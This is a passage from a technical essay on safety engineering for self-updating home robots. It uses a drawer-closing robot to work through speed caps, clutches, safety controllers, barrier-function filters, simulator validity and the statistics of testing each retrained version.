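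Such a limit is also much easier to check than a policy. An engineer can show that a speed limit works without understanding any of the policy's parameters. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends enforcing limits while a machine runs, partly because it is not yet possible to completely verify realistic learned systems.

### What a speed cap achieves

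Suppose the robot's arm has an effective mass of 4 kg. Effective mass is how heavy the arm feels to whatever it hits, which is usually less than its total weight. The figure is realistic, since Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, calculated 4.26 kg at the point of contact for the arm they tested. Suppose also that the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 2.5 m/s². Then:

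impact energy = ½ × mass × speed²

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking)

The manufacturer assessed the hand at speeds up to 0.25 metres per second (m/s). If training rewards closing drawers quickly and nothing limits the hand's speed, the policy might learn to move it at 1.0 m/s. The last column of the table below shows how far away the robot must detect someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s to stop before they meet.

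| Hand speed | Impact energy | Stopping distance | Distance at which it must notice a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.125 J | about 4 cm | 36 cm |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.5 J | 10 cm | 58 cm |
| 1.0 m/s | 2 J | 30 cm | 1.1 m |

A hand moving four times as fast has 16 times the kinetic energy and needs eight times the distance to stop. A fixed cap of 0.25 m/s prevents both increases by limiting the hand to the speed in the first row, whatever speed the policy commands.

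Thumm and colleagues list how much energy a blunt robot part may transfer to different parts of the body, using a final draft of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-2. The limits are 1.6 J for the chest, 0.49 J for the hand and 0.11 J for the face. At 1.0 m/s, the drawer robot would exceed all three. At 0.25 m/s, it stays well below the hand limit but slightly exceeds the face limit. A toddler's face can be level with a drawer handle, so 0.2 m/s, which gives 0.08 J, would be a better cap for this task.

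A constant speed cap reduces how much a robot gets done. Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks, next to a stationary arm. They then simulated the arm moving among the recorded people under different safety rules. With a cap of 0.25 m/s, the arm completed 38.5% as much of its planned movement as an unrestricted arm. When it had to stop whenever anyone came within 1.17 metres of its base, it completed only 6.8%. Their own method, which slowed the arm only when it might touch someone, reached 92.6%.

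The method always keeps a safe way to stop available. In each control cycle, the software plans one more step of the intended movement, followed by a complete braking manoeuvre. It calculates everywhere the arm and the person could be during the step and the braking, and allows the step only if any possible contact would stay below the energy limits. Otherwise, the arm follows the braking manoeuvre from the last plan that passed. The guarantee holds for any policy, but it assumes that the robot can locate the person.

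### Putting limits out of the policy's reach

Mechanical limits are the ones software can influence least. A small motor can't push harder than its size allows, and a slip clutch slips above a set force. Suppose a clutch limits the drawer robot's pull to 40 newtons, roughly the weight of a 4-kilogram bag. A robot that started at 10 newtons and learned to pull half a percent harder each night would reach that limit after about nine months, and its pull would stop increasing.

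The clutch would also reduce the risk of tipping furniture. With its drawers closed, a chest that weighs 30 kg and is 40 cm deep starts to tip at about 59 newtons if the robot pulls a handle one metre above the floor. With several drawers open, the weight shifts forward and 40 newtons might be enough, so the manufacturer would also want a rule that the robot opens one drawer at a time. However, the clutch would prevent the robot from opening a stuck drawer that needs 60 newtons.

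A separate safety controller is a small computer with fixed code and its own sensors on the joints. If the hand goes too fast, the controller slows or stops the motors without any input from the policy. Engineers can estimate how often such hardware will fail from the known failure rates of its parts, but no comparable calculation exists for a policy that has learned to move gently. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens emergency-stop design with about seven dangerous failures per billion hours. If all 10,000 drawer robots had a system this reliable and ran day and night, the fleet would have about two such failures every three years.

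The safety controller can also enforce no-go zones that the hand may not enter, such as the space above a hob. This is one way to meet the EU's requirement that self-evolving machines stay within a defined movement space. The controller needs only joint sensors to enforce a zone defined relative to the robot's own body. A zone defined on a map of the kitchen is less dependable, because a 10 cm error in the robot's estimate of its own position shifts the zone by 10 cm.

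No-go zones are hard to apply to a robot that has to touch things. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a filter that keeps a remotely operated humanoid away from objects its depth camera detects, except for one target that the operator selects. The drawer robot would need a similar exception for the handle. But if its learned policy chooses the target, the policy can switch off some of the limits placed on it. It would be safer for the owner to register each drawer once and for the safety controller to store the list.

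Even a separate controller may share weaknesses with the policy. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026), a position paper, argues that separating the two in the design does not prove they are independent. The manufacturer also has to examine shared sensors, power, processors, memory and timing. If both use the same camera, for example, a smear of flour on the lens can blind both.

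Using two computers avoids some of this but costs more and takes up more space. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) instead run the learned controller and the safety software on one chip. A hypervisor, a small program that controls access to the hardware, gives each its own memory and processor time. The learned controller runs on Linux, while the safety software handles the sensors and motors from a separate partition. If the learned controller crashes or responds late, the safety software can continue without it.

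### Handing over to a simpler controller

Sometimes a robot needs to do more than slow down. The Simplex architecture handles this with three parts: a high-performance controller that engineers don't fully trust, a simple controller that they have analysed thoroughly, and a monitor that selects which one drives the motors. Engineers developed it to try out new controllers and install updates on running machines, so it suits devices that keep changing.

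For the drawer robot, the learned policy would normally control the arm. The monitor would check the arm's position and speed many times a second and switch to the simple controller when the hand got too close to a limit, but early enough for that controller to prevent an accident. If the hand is moving at 1.0 m/s, the monitor has to switch at least 30 cm before the limit, because at 10 cm it is too late for the simple controller to prevent the accident.

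The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the policy. If it switches both ways at 30 cm, the two controllers may alternate rapidly and make the arm shake. Nesti and colleagues warn that badly managed switching can make a machine unstable. One remedy is to return control only when the hand is at least 40 cm away.

The checking can be very fast. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built a monitor for mobile robots that follow a path. Its decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, under a tenth of the control period. The system stayed safe when they injected faults, and also when the main controller had been trained by imitation. It has several simple controllers available, which lets the learned controller use more of the robot's range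 before the monitor has to intervene.

Nesti and colleagues tested their version on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, and it prevented failures caused by the learned part. Stopping is usually enough to make a rover safe. A kitchen arm is harder to make safe because the right reaction depends on what it is doing. If the robot has trapped someone's fingers in a drawer, it should open the drawer a few centimetres. If it is carrying a hot pan, it should slow down gently and keep hold of the pan. The simple controller therefore has to distinguish these situations, and each added situation makes it more complex.

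### A barrier function for one joint

A control barrier function corrects the policy's command gradually instead of taking over. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) defines safety as never leaving a *safe set*, the set of all states the designer allows.

Take a single joint that slides the hand forward. Let *x* be the hand's position, *x*_max the furthest point it may reach, and *u* the forward speed that the policy commands. The barrier function is the remaining gap:

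h(x) = x_max − x

The safe set is every position where h(x) ≥ 0. When the hand moves forward at speed *u*, the gap shrinks at that speed, so the rate of change of h is −u. The filter requires

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h,

where α is a positive number chosen by the engineer. The gap may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small. For this joint, the condition becomes u ≤ α(x_max − x), and the smallest correction that satisfies it is

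u_safe = the smaller of u and α(x_max − x).

Suppose α is 2 per second and the hand is 10 cm from the limit. The highest permitted speed is then 0.2 m/s. The filter leaves a command of 0.15 m/s unchanged and reduces a command of 0.5 m/s to 0.2 m/s. At 5 cm, the maximum is 0.1 m/s, and at the limit the filter allows no forward movement. The formula doesn't depend on how the policy computed *u*, so it works equally well after an update.

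On a real arm, the engineer can't choose α freely, since at 1.0 m/s a value of 2.5 already needs the arm's full braking of 2.5 m/s². Many robots also control force instead of speed, and force affects the gap only indirectly. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the basic condition then doesn't contain the command, so a filter has nothing to correct. Engineers can instead use a more complex condition that accounts for speed, for example by subtracting the braking distance from the gap.

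Sometimes no safe command exists. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, study cases in which the safety condition conflicts with what the motors can do. A hand moving at 1.0 m/s needs 20 cm to brake, even with no reaction time, so it can't stop in time if it is only 10 cm from its limit. The filter has to act earlier. Limits can also conflict with each other, for instance when a child stands on one side of the arm and another person stands on the other. Many filters then break the limits by as little as possible, which is sensible but means the limits are no longer guaranteed to hold.

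### Tests on humanoid robots

In *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*, Morton, Mohnot and Pavone (2026) added barrier filters to existing policies without retraining them. The policies make a Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall, copy a person's movements. One filter adjusts the target movement before it reaches the policy, and the other corrects the motor commands the policy produces.

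In one simulation, a robot copied a person crossing their arms. With one of the policies tested and no filter, parts of the robot collided with each other in 37.6% of frames. Filtering the target movement reduced this to 8.5%, filtering the motor commands reduced it to 0.35%, and filtering both reduced it to 0.02%. A policy can overshoot even a safe target, so limits have to apply to the motor commands it produces as well as the target movement it receives.

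On the real robot, the filter on motor commands alone let the hand go slightly too far during a fast chop towards a table, because its model of the robot didn't quite match the real machine. A manufacturer can allow for such errors by placing the limit a little before the point of danger. The researchers also gave the filter the table's position, but a home robot would have to find the table itself.

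*SHIELD* (2025) reports a bigger problem from an inaccurate model. With an ordinary barrier filter, a walking G1 robot either hit an obstacle or was so cautious that it took almost twice as long to reach its goal. *SHIELD* learns how the robot's real movements differ from the model and adjusts its caution to match, which got the robot past the obstacle.

*CBF-RL* puts the safety into the policy instead. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, used a barrier filter during training and also gave the policy a lower reward whenever the filter had to correct it. The aim was a policy that no longer needs the filter once training is over. They compared versions of the method in a simple two-dimensional simulation, in which a moving dot had to reach a goal without hitting anything. Success rates over 1,000 random layouts were:

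| How they trained the policy | Filter on in use | Filter off in use |
|---|---|---|
| With the filter and the reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| With the filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| With the reward only | not reported | 91.9% |
| With neither | not reported | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy that had never had one, presumably because the filter had always prevented its mistakes. If a manufacturer trains a robot with a filter and a later update accidentally disables the filter, the robot could be more dangerous than one trained without one.

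Yang and colleagues then used a simulator to train policies for walking around obstacles and climbing stairs, and tested them on a real G1 with no filter running. The robot avoided obstacles even when its operator steered it into them. It also climbed steps 30 cm high, which a policy trained without the method failed to do. The paper gives no success rate for the real robot. *DODGER* (2026) reports a similar result for a humanoid walking among moving obstacles, also without a filter.

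However, caution built into a policy isn't a fixed limit for a device that learns after sale, because later training can erase it. Neither study tested whether the caution remained after further training on other tasks. The method is a good way to reduce the corrections a policy needs, but the manufacturer should also keep a filter running. Even with the best policy in the simulation, turning the filter off raised failures from 1.0% to 7.3%.

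Nguyen and colleagues also favour keeping an understandable, physics-based component outside the learned policy. But they argue that a robot should learn and update its safe set, because its body and surroundings change. They are right that a limit can go out of date, for instance when a new gripper is two centimetres longer. But a limit that the robot can learn to loosen no longer protects people from what the robot learns. A reasonable compromise is to let the robot tighten its limits by itself but let only the manufacturer loosen them.

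### Where fixed limits fail

A speed limit that is safe for a blunt robot hand may not be safe when the hand holds a knife, because even a slow movement can cut someone. Thumm and colleagues use a limit of 0.02 J for a sharp edge pressing on a trapped body part. The drawer robot's arm reaches that energy at 0.1 m/s and has about six times as much at the permitted 0.25 m/s. The robot could carry every object at 0.1 m/s or slower in case it is sharp, but it would then need at least ten seconds to move a cup one metre.

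The energy calculation left out the drawer. If a full drawer weighs 6 kg, the moving mass is 10 kg and the energy at 0.25 m/s is about 0.31 J instead of 0.125 J, which is still below the blunt limit for a hand. But the drawer can also trap fingers, and that injury depends on how hard and how long it presses. The motors may keep pushing after the drawer stops against someone's fingers. Stopping them as soon as they meet resistance limits the squeezing, although Thumm and colleagues note that this reaction comes too late to do much about the first impact.

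A better solution would be for the robot to stop closing each drawer when 3 cm remain, which leaves more room than a finger needs. This would work even if the hand detector failed, but the robot would need the exact closed position of each drawer, and its owner would have to accept drawers that never fully close.

Any limit that depends on detecting people fails when the robot misses someone. The fast method that Thumm and colleagues tested relied on motion-tracking equipment to locate people. A home robot would have only its own sensors, and a toddler behind an open drawer may be mostly hidden. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reports a similar concern from Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit about children, pets, clutter and half-hidden objects. If the robot misses a child and moves at full speed, the hand hits with 2 J.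 The constant cap is slower, but it applies whether or not the robot detects the child. A manufacturer that wants more speed should allow it only when the sensors can confirm that the whole area is empty, and at 1.0 m/s that area has to extend at least 1.1 metres.

Even an emergency stop can be dangerous if it cuts the power to a two-legged robot, because the robot may fall. If a 40-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops by half a metre, the fall releases about 200 J, a hundred times the energy of the fast arm. The robot therefore has to keep balancing while it stops, so the stop depends on a working balance controller.

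Ding and colleagues at Siemens examined this with a G1 in a partly enclosed 3 by 1.5 metre work area. A light curtain across the open side detects anyone entering, and a separate safety computer sends the robot a wireless command to stop. They could use established methods to assess everything up to that command, but not the robot's response to it. The robot took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop, partly because a robot with one foot in the air generally has to finish its step. They put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds, in which someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers nearly 1.8 metres. They also cut the wireless connection in 12 tests, and each time the robot stopped without falling, after 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but 12 tests are too few to show that falls are rare.

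Protective falling is a last resort for when balance fails. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to recognise when a G1 can no longer avoid falling and a second to control the fall. Compared with unprotected falls, this cut peak contact forces by 68.3% and prevented 99.3% of collisions involving the robot's fragile parts. The training penalised impacts to the robot's head and hands about 2,000 times as heavily as impacts to its torso, but it didn't account for anyone underneath. Lower forces might also help a bystander, although the study didn't test this. For a home with small children, a wide wheeled base that stays upright without power is much better protection.

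### Limiting actions by what they mean

A speed limit is the same whether a robot is holding a spoon or a knife, so researchers are also trying to set limits that depend on what the robot is holding and what is nearby. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024), a language model receives a labelled 3D map of the scene and suggests common-sense rules. For example, a robot carrying a cup of water shouldn't move it over a laptop or tilt it too far. Software turns these rules into barrier functions, which correct the robot's movements in the usual way.

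The filter can enforce its rules as reliably as any other barrier filter, but those rules depend on the language model and the map. If the map labels the laptop as a book, the filter will let the device carry the water over it. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) works from camera images and a written rule, without being given the objects' positions. Its tests are simulated and its rules are simple, such as avoiding a named obstacle or stacking coloured blocks in a set order. A household rule like "don't leave anything sharp where a child can reach it" is much harder to enforce, because the filter has to determine what is sharp, how far a child can reach and whether a child might come in later.

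There is little evidence yet about how reliable such limits would be in a home. Even the trained refusals that Chen and colleagues tested sometimes failed when safe and hazardous scenes looked alike. Nguyen and colleagues describe ShieldAgent, which turns written safety policies into rules, checks another software agent's actions against them, and catches 90.1% of violations. If one in every 1,000 of the fleet's 200,000 daily drawer uses broke a rule, a checker with that success rate would miss about 20 violations a day. Such a checker would be a useful extra layer but is far too unreliable to replace a speed cap.

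The manufacturer can get some of the same benefit by turning a rule about meaning into one about position. For example, it can forbid the drawer robot's hand to pass the front panel of any drawer. The robot could then pull the handle but not reach inside, which would keep it from taking out a knife without the system having to recognise knives. The safety controller can enforce this rule using the joint sensors and the drawer's registered position. But the robot would also be unable to put the cutlery away, which some customers would consider the main reason to buy it.

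## Testing a learned change before release

Fixed limits don't cover everything a learned action can do, so the manufacturer also has to test each new version before customers get it. Suppose engineers have trained a version of the drawer robot that opens and closes drawers, and it is still on the company's computers. It makes sense to run the quick tests before the slow ones, and to keep people away from the robot until the last step.

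| Step | What the engineers do | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State what changed | List the new data, reward, settings and intended actions | Side effects of training that nobody intended |
| 2. Repeat the protected safety tests | Check every behaviour that is known to protect people | Protective behaviours that nobody put on the list |
| 3. Try the new action, alone and combined with old ones | Run a few dozen attempts of each at a fenced-off drawer | Rare faults and long chains of actions |
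| 4. Simulate it | Run thousands of attempts in varied kitchens | Errors in how the simulator handles contact and friction |
| 5. Test a real robot with dummies and instrumented objects | Measure forces on artificial hands, drawers and furniture | The way real people and children move |
| 6. Test it in supervised homes | Have trained staff watch, ready to press stop | Rare faults, and what people do when nobody is watching |

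### From a written statement to the first drawer

The statement of what changed should cover all five of the robot's components, and it is most useful if it includes predictions. The engineers might write that the robot will pull handles with less than 30 newtons and will pause for children as often as before. A pull of 38 newtons would still be within the clutch's 40-newton limit, but it would show the engineers that training had an effect they didn't expect. They can also feed the same recorded scenes to the old and new versions and examine those where the commands differ most. This reveals some changes that the statement left out, but only in situations that a robot has already recorded.

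Training a device on new tasks can erase old behaviour. A regression test checks for this by repeating earlier tests after a change. For the drawer robot, these would include tests that it still pauses for a child-sized dummy, stops on contact, keeps hold of a hot pan and stays still without an instruction. A version that fails any of these tests should not be released, however well it handles drawers.

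A short regression test detects a large drop in performance but not a small one. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each version. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, gives an example in which one policy scores 18 percentage points higher than another over 20 trials each, but there is still more than a 10% chance that the lower-scoring policy is better. If the robot paused for the dummy in all 20 trials last month and in 19 of 20 today, the engineers can't tell whether anything has changed until they run many more trials.

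New skills also have to work alongside old ones. If a robot with ten skills learns two more, opening drawers and closing them, the engineers can test all 42 new ordered pairs of different skills. There are 600 new sequences of three, so they have to use the hazard list to choose which to test, such as opening a low drawer, picking up a pan and carrying it past the open drawer. They should also interrupt the robot halfway and start it with the drawer already half open.

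### How well simulators predict real robots

In simulation, the policy controls a robot that exists only in software. Engineers can use a physics simulator, which calculates movement and contact from equations, or a learned world model, which is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what the robot's cameras will see after each command. Both let engineers test the policy in thousands of simulated kitchens in a night without endangering anyone.

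Several recent studies report that simulators predict average success well. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six policies run through a learned world model, with 540 evaluations in total. A correlation near 1 means that policies that score higher in simulation also score higher on real robots. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects in a physics simulator. For opening and closing things, which is more relevant to drawers, the correlation was positive but less certain because there were fewer real trials.

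Precise tasks are harder to simulate. *X2Real* (2026) reported a correlation between simulated and real results of 0.96 for general tasks, but 0.74 with three precision tasks included. On one task, putting glasses on a wooden shelf, the policy succeeded in 70% of real attempts and none of the simulated ones.

Simulated success rates can also be far off even when they correlate closely with real ones. Every policy in *SO-101 Bench* (2026) did better in simulation than on the real robot, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Paired simulated and real attempts had the same outcome in 56% to 91% of cases, depending on the policy. In 57 of the 67 disagreements, the simulated robot succeeded and the real one failed. One policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones, largely because the real plastic bin was much lighter and easier to knock out of place. A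 drawer that is lighter or stickier than its simulated copy could cause the same kind of error.

Learned world models can overstate how well a robot will perform. The two compared in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look easier than they were. *DreamTrue* (2026) checked earlier models against a physics simulator, not a real robot, and found that they sometimes showed a completed task after the gripper had missed the object. Its own model cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

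Simulation is still a good way to reject bad versions early. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), a toy-packing policy performed best after 5,000 rounds of training and much worse after 7,000. The decline appeared both in the simulator and on the real robot.

A simulation that predicts how often a robot succeeds may not predict how often it acts unsafely. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang et al., 2026) tested three policies in simulation and on a real arm. The tasks included taking an object from a cluttered table and opening a drawer after clearing its path. An attempt counted as unsafe if the arm broke a rule, such as not knocking anything over. The simulated and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 for success, but only 0.09 for unsafe attempts. Each number in the table is out of 90 attempts, 30 for each policy.

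| Task and setting | Unsafe in simulation | Unsafe on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Cluttered table, familiar scene | 0 | 4 |
| Cluttered table, objects moved or recoloured | 0 | 53 |
| Drawer, familiar scene | 27 | 29 |
| Drawer, objects moved or recoloured | 19 | 37 |

A manufacturer that relied on simulation would have reported no unsafe attempts for the cluttered table, and would have chosen the wrong policy based on the altered drawer scenes. In the drawer scenes, the policy with the fewest unsafe attempts in simulation (4 out of 30) had the most on the real arm (19), while the policy with the most in simulation (9) had the fewest on the real arm (4). Some of the difference may come from the method, since the real scenes only roughly matched the simulated ones, and a person scored the real attempts while software scored the simulated ones. But the gap on the cluttered table, with 0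 unsafe attempts in simulation and 53 on the real arm, is too large to ignore.

A likely reason is that harm often depends on the details of contact. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* notes that small errors in friction or force control can make a correct action hazardous and argues that the gap between simulation and reality should be part of the safety argument.

Simulation can still show that a dangerous action is possible, even when it can't show how often it will happen. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, used Google DeepMind's video model to look for unsafe behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it when told to close the laptop. Both actions happened again when the team recreated the scenes with real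 props. The drawer robot's engineers could search for trapped fingers in the same way, then reproduce each case with a dummy. But the video model's episodes lasted only eight seconds, and it simulated contact and small objects poorly, so it might miss a drawer that closes slowly on a finger.

It also helps if the simulator scores damage as well as success, as the one described in *OopsieVerse* (2026) does. On a real robot arm, a policy trained on demonstrations filtered by the damage score acted 60% more safely than one trained without the filter. The policy trained without the filter often spilled water on a laptop or pushed a fragile bottle off a shelf.

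Engineers can correct a simulator's bias by pairing some simulated trials with real ones. In Badithela, Snyder and colleagues' *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), the estimate is:

estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

If a policy averages 0.90 over thousands of simulated trials, but its real scores average 0.15 lower than its simulated scores in 60 paired trials, its estimated real-world average is 0.75. Correcting the simulated average this way reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25% when the paired scores had a correlation of 0.72 and by more than 20% when it was 0.59, but gave no reduction when it was −0.05. These results were for average scores for moving objects. The method would help much less with rare injuries, because 60 real trials would probably include no injuries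 to compare with the simulated ones.

### Dummies, instrumented drawers and supervised homes

Next, the engineers build a drawer with force sensors in its handle and front edge, and put artificial fingers in the gap. They measure the peak force and how long the drawer keeps pressing, since either can cause injury. Sensors under a chest of drawers can show how close it comes to tipping when the robot pulls.

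Mulkana and colleagues treated 50 newtons as the limit for safe contact in their simulated handovers. When they tested a real arm that took small objects from people, the force stayed below 10 newtons. They attributed small differences from the simulation to joint friction, motor delays and the way the simulator modelled contact. A safety filter was running during these trials, so the result applies to the policy and filter together. The drawer robot's engineers should run their tests with the filter on, but also record how often it corrects the policy. If the new version needs ten times as many corrections as the old one, its policy has got worse even if the forces on the dummy are the same.

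A dummy hand doesn't flinch, grab the drawer or reach in at the last moment, and it may look different from a real hand to the robot's detector. Engineers therefore test in homes, with furniture anchored, knives removed and a trained supervisor ready to stop the robot. They should count every stop as a failure, even if the robot might have corrected itself, because otherwise a supervisor who reacts quickly can make a dangerous version look safe.

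### What a clean record proves

Suppose the robot closes a drawer 300 times without a harmful event. If the true chance of harm is *p* each time, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that would give a clean run 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials can't show that. For the 10,000 drawer robots and their 200,000 uses a day, the bounds would mean:

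| Clean trials | Upper bound on failures | Harmful events a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | about 28,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 |
| 4.2 million | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 a week |

At one trial a minute, a test robot running continuously would take three weeks to complete 30,000 trials and eight years to complete 4.2 million. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the engineers would need about 47,000 trials in total to keep the bound below 1 in 10,000. If they fixed the fault by retraining, they would have a new version to test.

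Manufacturers can do much better by deliberately testing the dangerous situation. Suppose a hand is in the gap in one of every 1,000 drawer uses. If the robot passes 3,000 trials with a dummy hand in the gap every time, the bound is 1 in 1,000 for those situations and 1 in a million for all uses, or one event every five days. Without a dummy, it takes ten times as many trials to reach a bound of 20 events a day. The calculation depends on the guess about how often hands are in the gap, and it covers trapped fingers but not other hazards such as tipping furniture.

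All these figures assume independent trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which uses an exact version of the bound, meets this condition by starting every simulated trial from a fresh random state. Real trials are harder to keep independent. *Physical AI* warns that a shared setup, the same operator or continuous running can link their results. If engineers run all 30,000 trials on one drawer, the results may not hold for other drawers.

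*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* also notes that the strength of claims about unfamiliar objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of attempts. A trial that closes each of 30 drawers 1,000 times has a sample of only 30 for estimating what share of drawers cause trouble. Even if none of them does, up to about 10% of other drawers still might. Likewise, two weeks in 20 supervised homes would give 5,600 drawer uses, but even if no problem appeared, one could still occur in about one home in seven.

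### Weekly retraining and old evidence

If the manufacturer retrains the policy every week, the 30,000 trials apply only to a version that will soon be replaced. Repeating them for each new version would take about 1.6 million trials a year and keep three test robots running day and night. The manufacturer can't add this week's clean trials to last week's, because the new policy may behave differently in the situations that matter.

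Repeated testing also raises the chance of approving a bad version by luck. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of passing a version that is just over the limit. If all 52 versions tested in a year were just over the limit, there would be a 93% chance that at least one passed.

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) deals with this by setting one error allowance for the system's whole life and dividing it among all future tests. In the simplest version, the shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which never add up to more than 1. With a total allowance of 5%, the test in week 52 would get only about 0.002%, and the drawer robot would need about 109,000 clean trials to establish a bound of 1 in 10,000.

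Their method, Dejavu, reduces this burden by passing a test's allowance to the next test whenever a version is approved. This works because a correct approval uses up none of the allowance, and after a wrong one the guarantee has already failed, so later tests can't make it fail again. After a long run of approvals, each test would have about 65% of the total allowance, and the drawer robot would need about 34,000 clean trials.

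Dejavu also gathers evidence without letting the new version act. It reweights recordings of the current version. If the new version is twice as likely as the current one to choose a recorded action, the harm that followed counts double, and the method multiplies these weights over a sequence of actions. Engineers can reuse the recordings to test another version after rejecting one, but once they approve a version they have to discard the recordings and collect new ones, partly because the next version will be developed from one that those recordings helped to select.

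The method can help with a gentler way to close drawers, but not with the first version that opens them, because a robot that has never pulled a handle has no recordings of doing so. The guarantee also concerns average harm and assumes that trials are independent and conditions stay the same. Tangri and Calliess allowed at most a 10% chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy and report that the method stayed within that limit on three simulated benchmarks, but conditions change more in a home than in a benchmark.

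The engineers who train the next version must not have used the test recordings, or learned from the test results why the last version failed. This is difficult in fleet learning, which trains on recordings from homes. The manufacturer could reserve some homes for testing and never train on their recordings. It should divide the data by home rather than by recording, because two recordings of the same drawer are so similar that training on one is nearly the same as training on the other.

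A fixed set of test cases becomes less reliable with reuse for a similar reason. Developers learn something about the cases from each result, and after enough attempts they may have a version that suits those cases and little else. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) studied this problem for medical software in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, a paper with co-authors from the US Food and Drug Administration. Under their procedures, developers learn only whether a version passed. Even so, each new version may depend on every earlier pass or fail, so there are 1,023 possible tests over ten updates. A simple correction for all of them would reject many good changes. By reusing the allowance for wrong approvals after an approval and accounting for the similarity between versions, the researchers approved more good changes while controlling the risk of approving a bad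 one.

If the clutch and the speed controller haven't changed, the tests that measured their limits still apply, whatever the policy has learned. But engineers have to check again that those limits suit the new action.

### Checks and measures proposed for self-updating robots

Nguyen and colleagues propose five checks for humanoid robots that keep changing themselves:

- **A limit on step size.** One update may change the robot only a little, so that people can detect and reverse a mistake.
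- **A simulated trial.** The new version has to pass in a simulator or world model before it reaches the robot.
- **No loss on protected skills.** An update may not make the robot worse at a listed set of safety-critical behaviours.
- **A match with the operator's intent.** The robot's goals must still be the ones that people want, especially if it wrote its own reward.
- **Human power to pause and reverse.** People can stop the learning, return to an earlier version and lock parts of the robot against change. Unlike the other checks, this one remains available after the update.

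These are proposals, and Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid system that explicitly enforces the rule on protected skills. The rule also has to specify the largest acceptable loss before anyone can test it, because no finite test can rule out a tiny loss. If the drawer robot had 20 protected behaviours and the manufacturer wanted to show a failure rate below 1% for each, every version would need about 6,000 failure-free trials in total.

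The step limit works better for fine adjustments than for new actions such as opening a drawer, which is a big step for a robot that has only picked things up. Many small steps in the same direction can also add up to a dangerous one. The simulated trial becomes less reliable as the robot wears and differs more from the simulated one, so engineers should simulate stiff joints and worn motors as well as a new arm.

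Nguyen and colleagues also propose four measures for tracking a robot over many updates. In their formulas, *ū* is a version's average usefulness, for example the share of its tasks it completes. Suppose *ū* falls from 90% to 60% when the owner installs a new kitchen, then rises to 75% after one update and 88% after two.

**Adaptation rate** is how quickly the robot recovers:

η = 1/Δ

Here Δ is the smallest number of updates needed to return *ū* to at least (1 − ε) times its old value, where ε is the shortfall the tester accepts. With ε at 5%, the target is 85.5%. The robot reaches it after two updates, so η is 0.5.

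**Transient cost** is the usefulness lost on the way:

A = sum of (ū before the change − ū after δ updates), for δ = 0 to Δ

For the new kitchen, that is 30 + 15 + 2 = 47 percentage points. Both measures concern usefulness, so a robot could score well on them by slamming drawers.

**Forgetting rate** is the average loss of earlier skills:

φ(τ) = average over all skills *k* of (best aₖ so far − aₖ(τ))

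In this formula, aₖ(τ) is how well version τ performs skill *k*. The formula compares each skill with its own best result, so an improvement in one can't cancel a loss in another. But because φ is an average, it can still obscure the loss of a critical skill. If a robot with 50 skills completely loses the one that makes it pause for children, φ rises by only 2 percentage points.

**Safety-regression rate** is the share of versions that broke the safety requirements:

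σ(T) = (number of versions outside the permitted region C) / T

The region C contains the versions that meet all the requirements, and T is the number of versions so far. One bad version in 52 gives a σ of 1.9%. But if that version ran in every home for a week, it handled 1.4 million drawer uses, so a manufacturer should also report how much each bad version was used.

### How a dangerous version can pass

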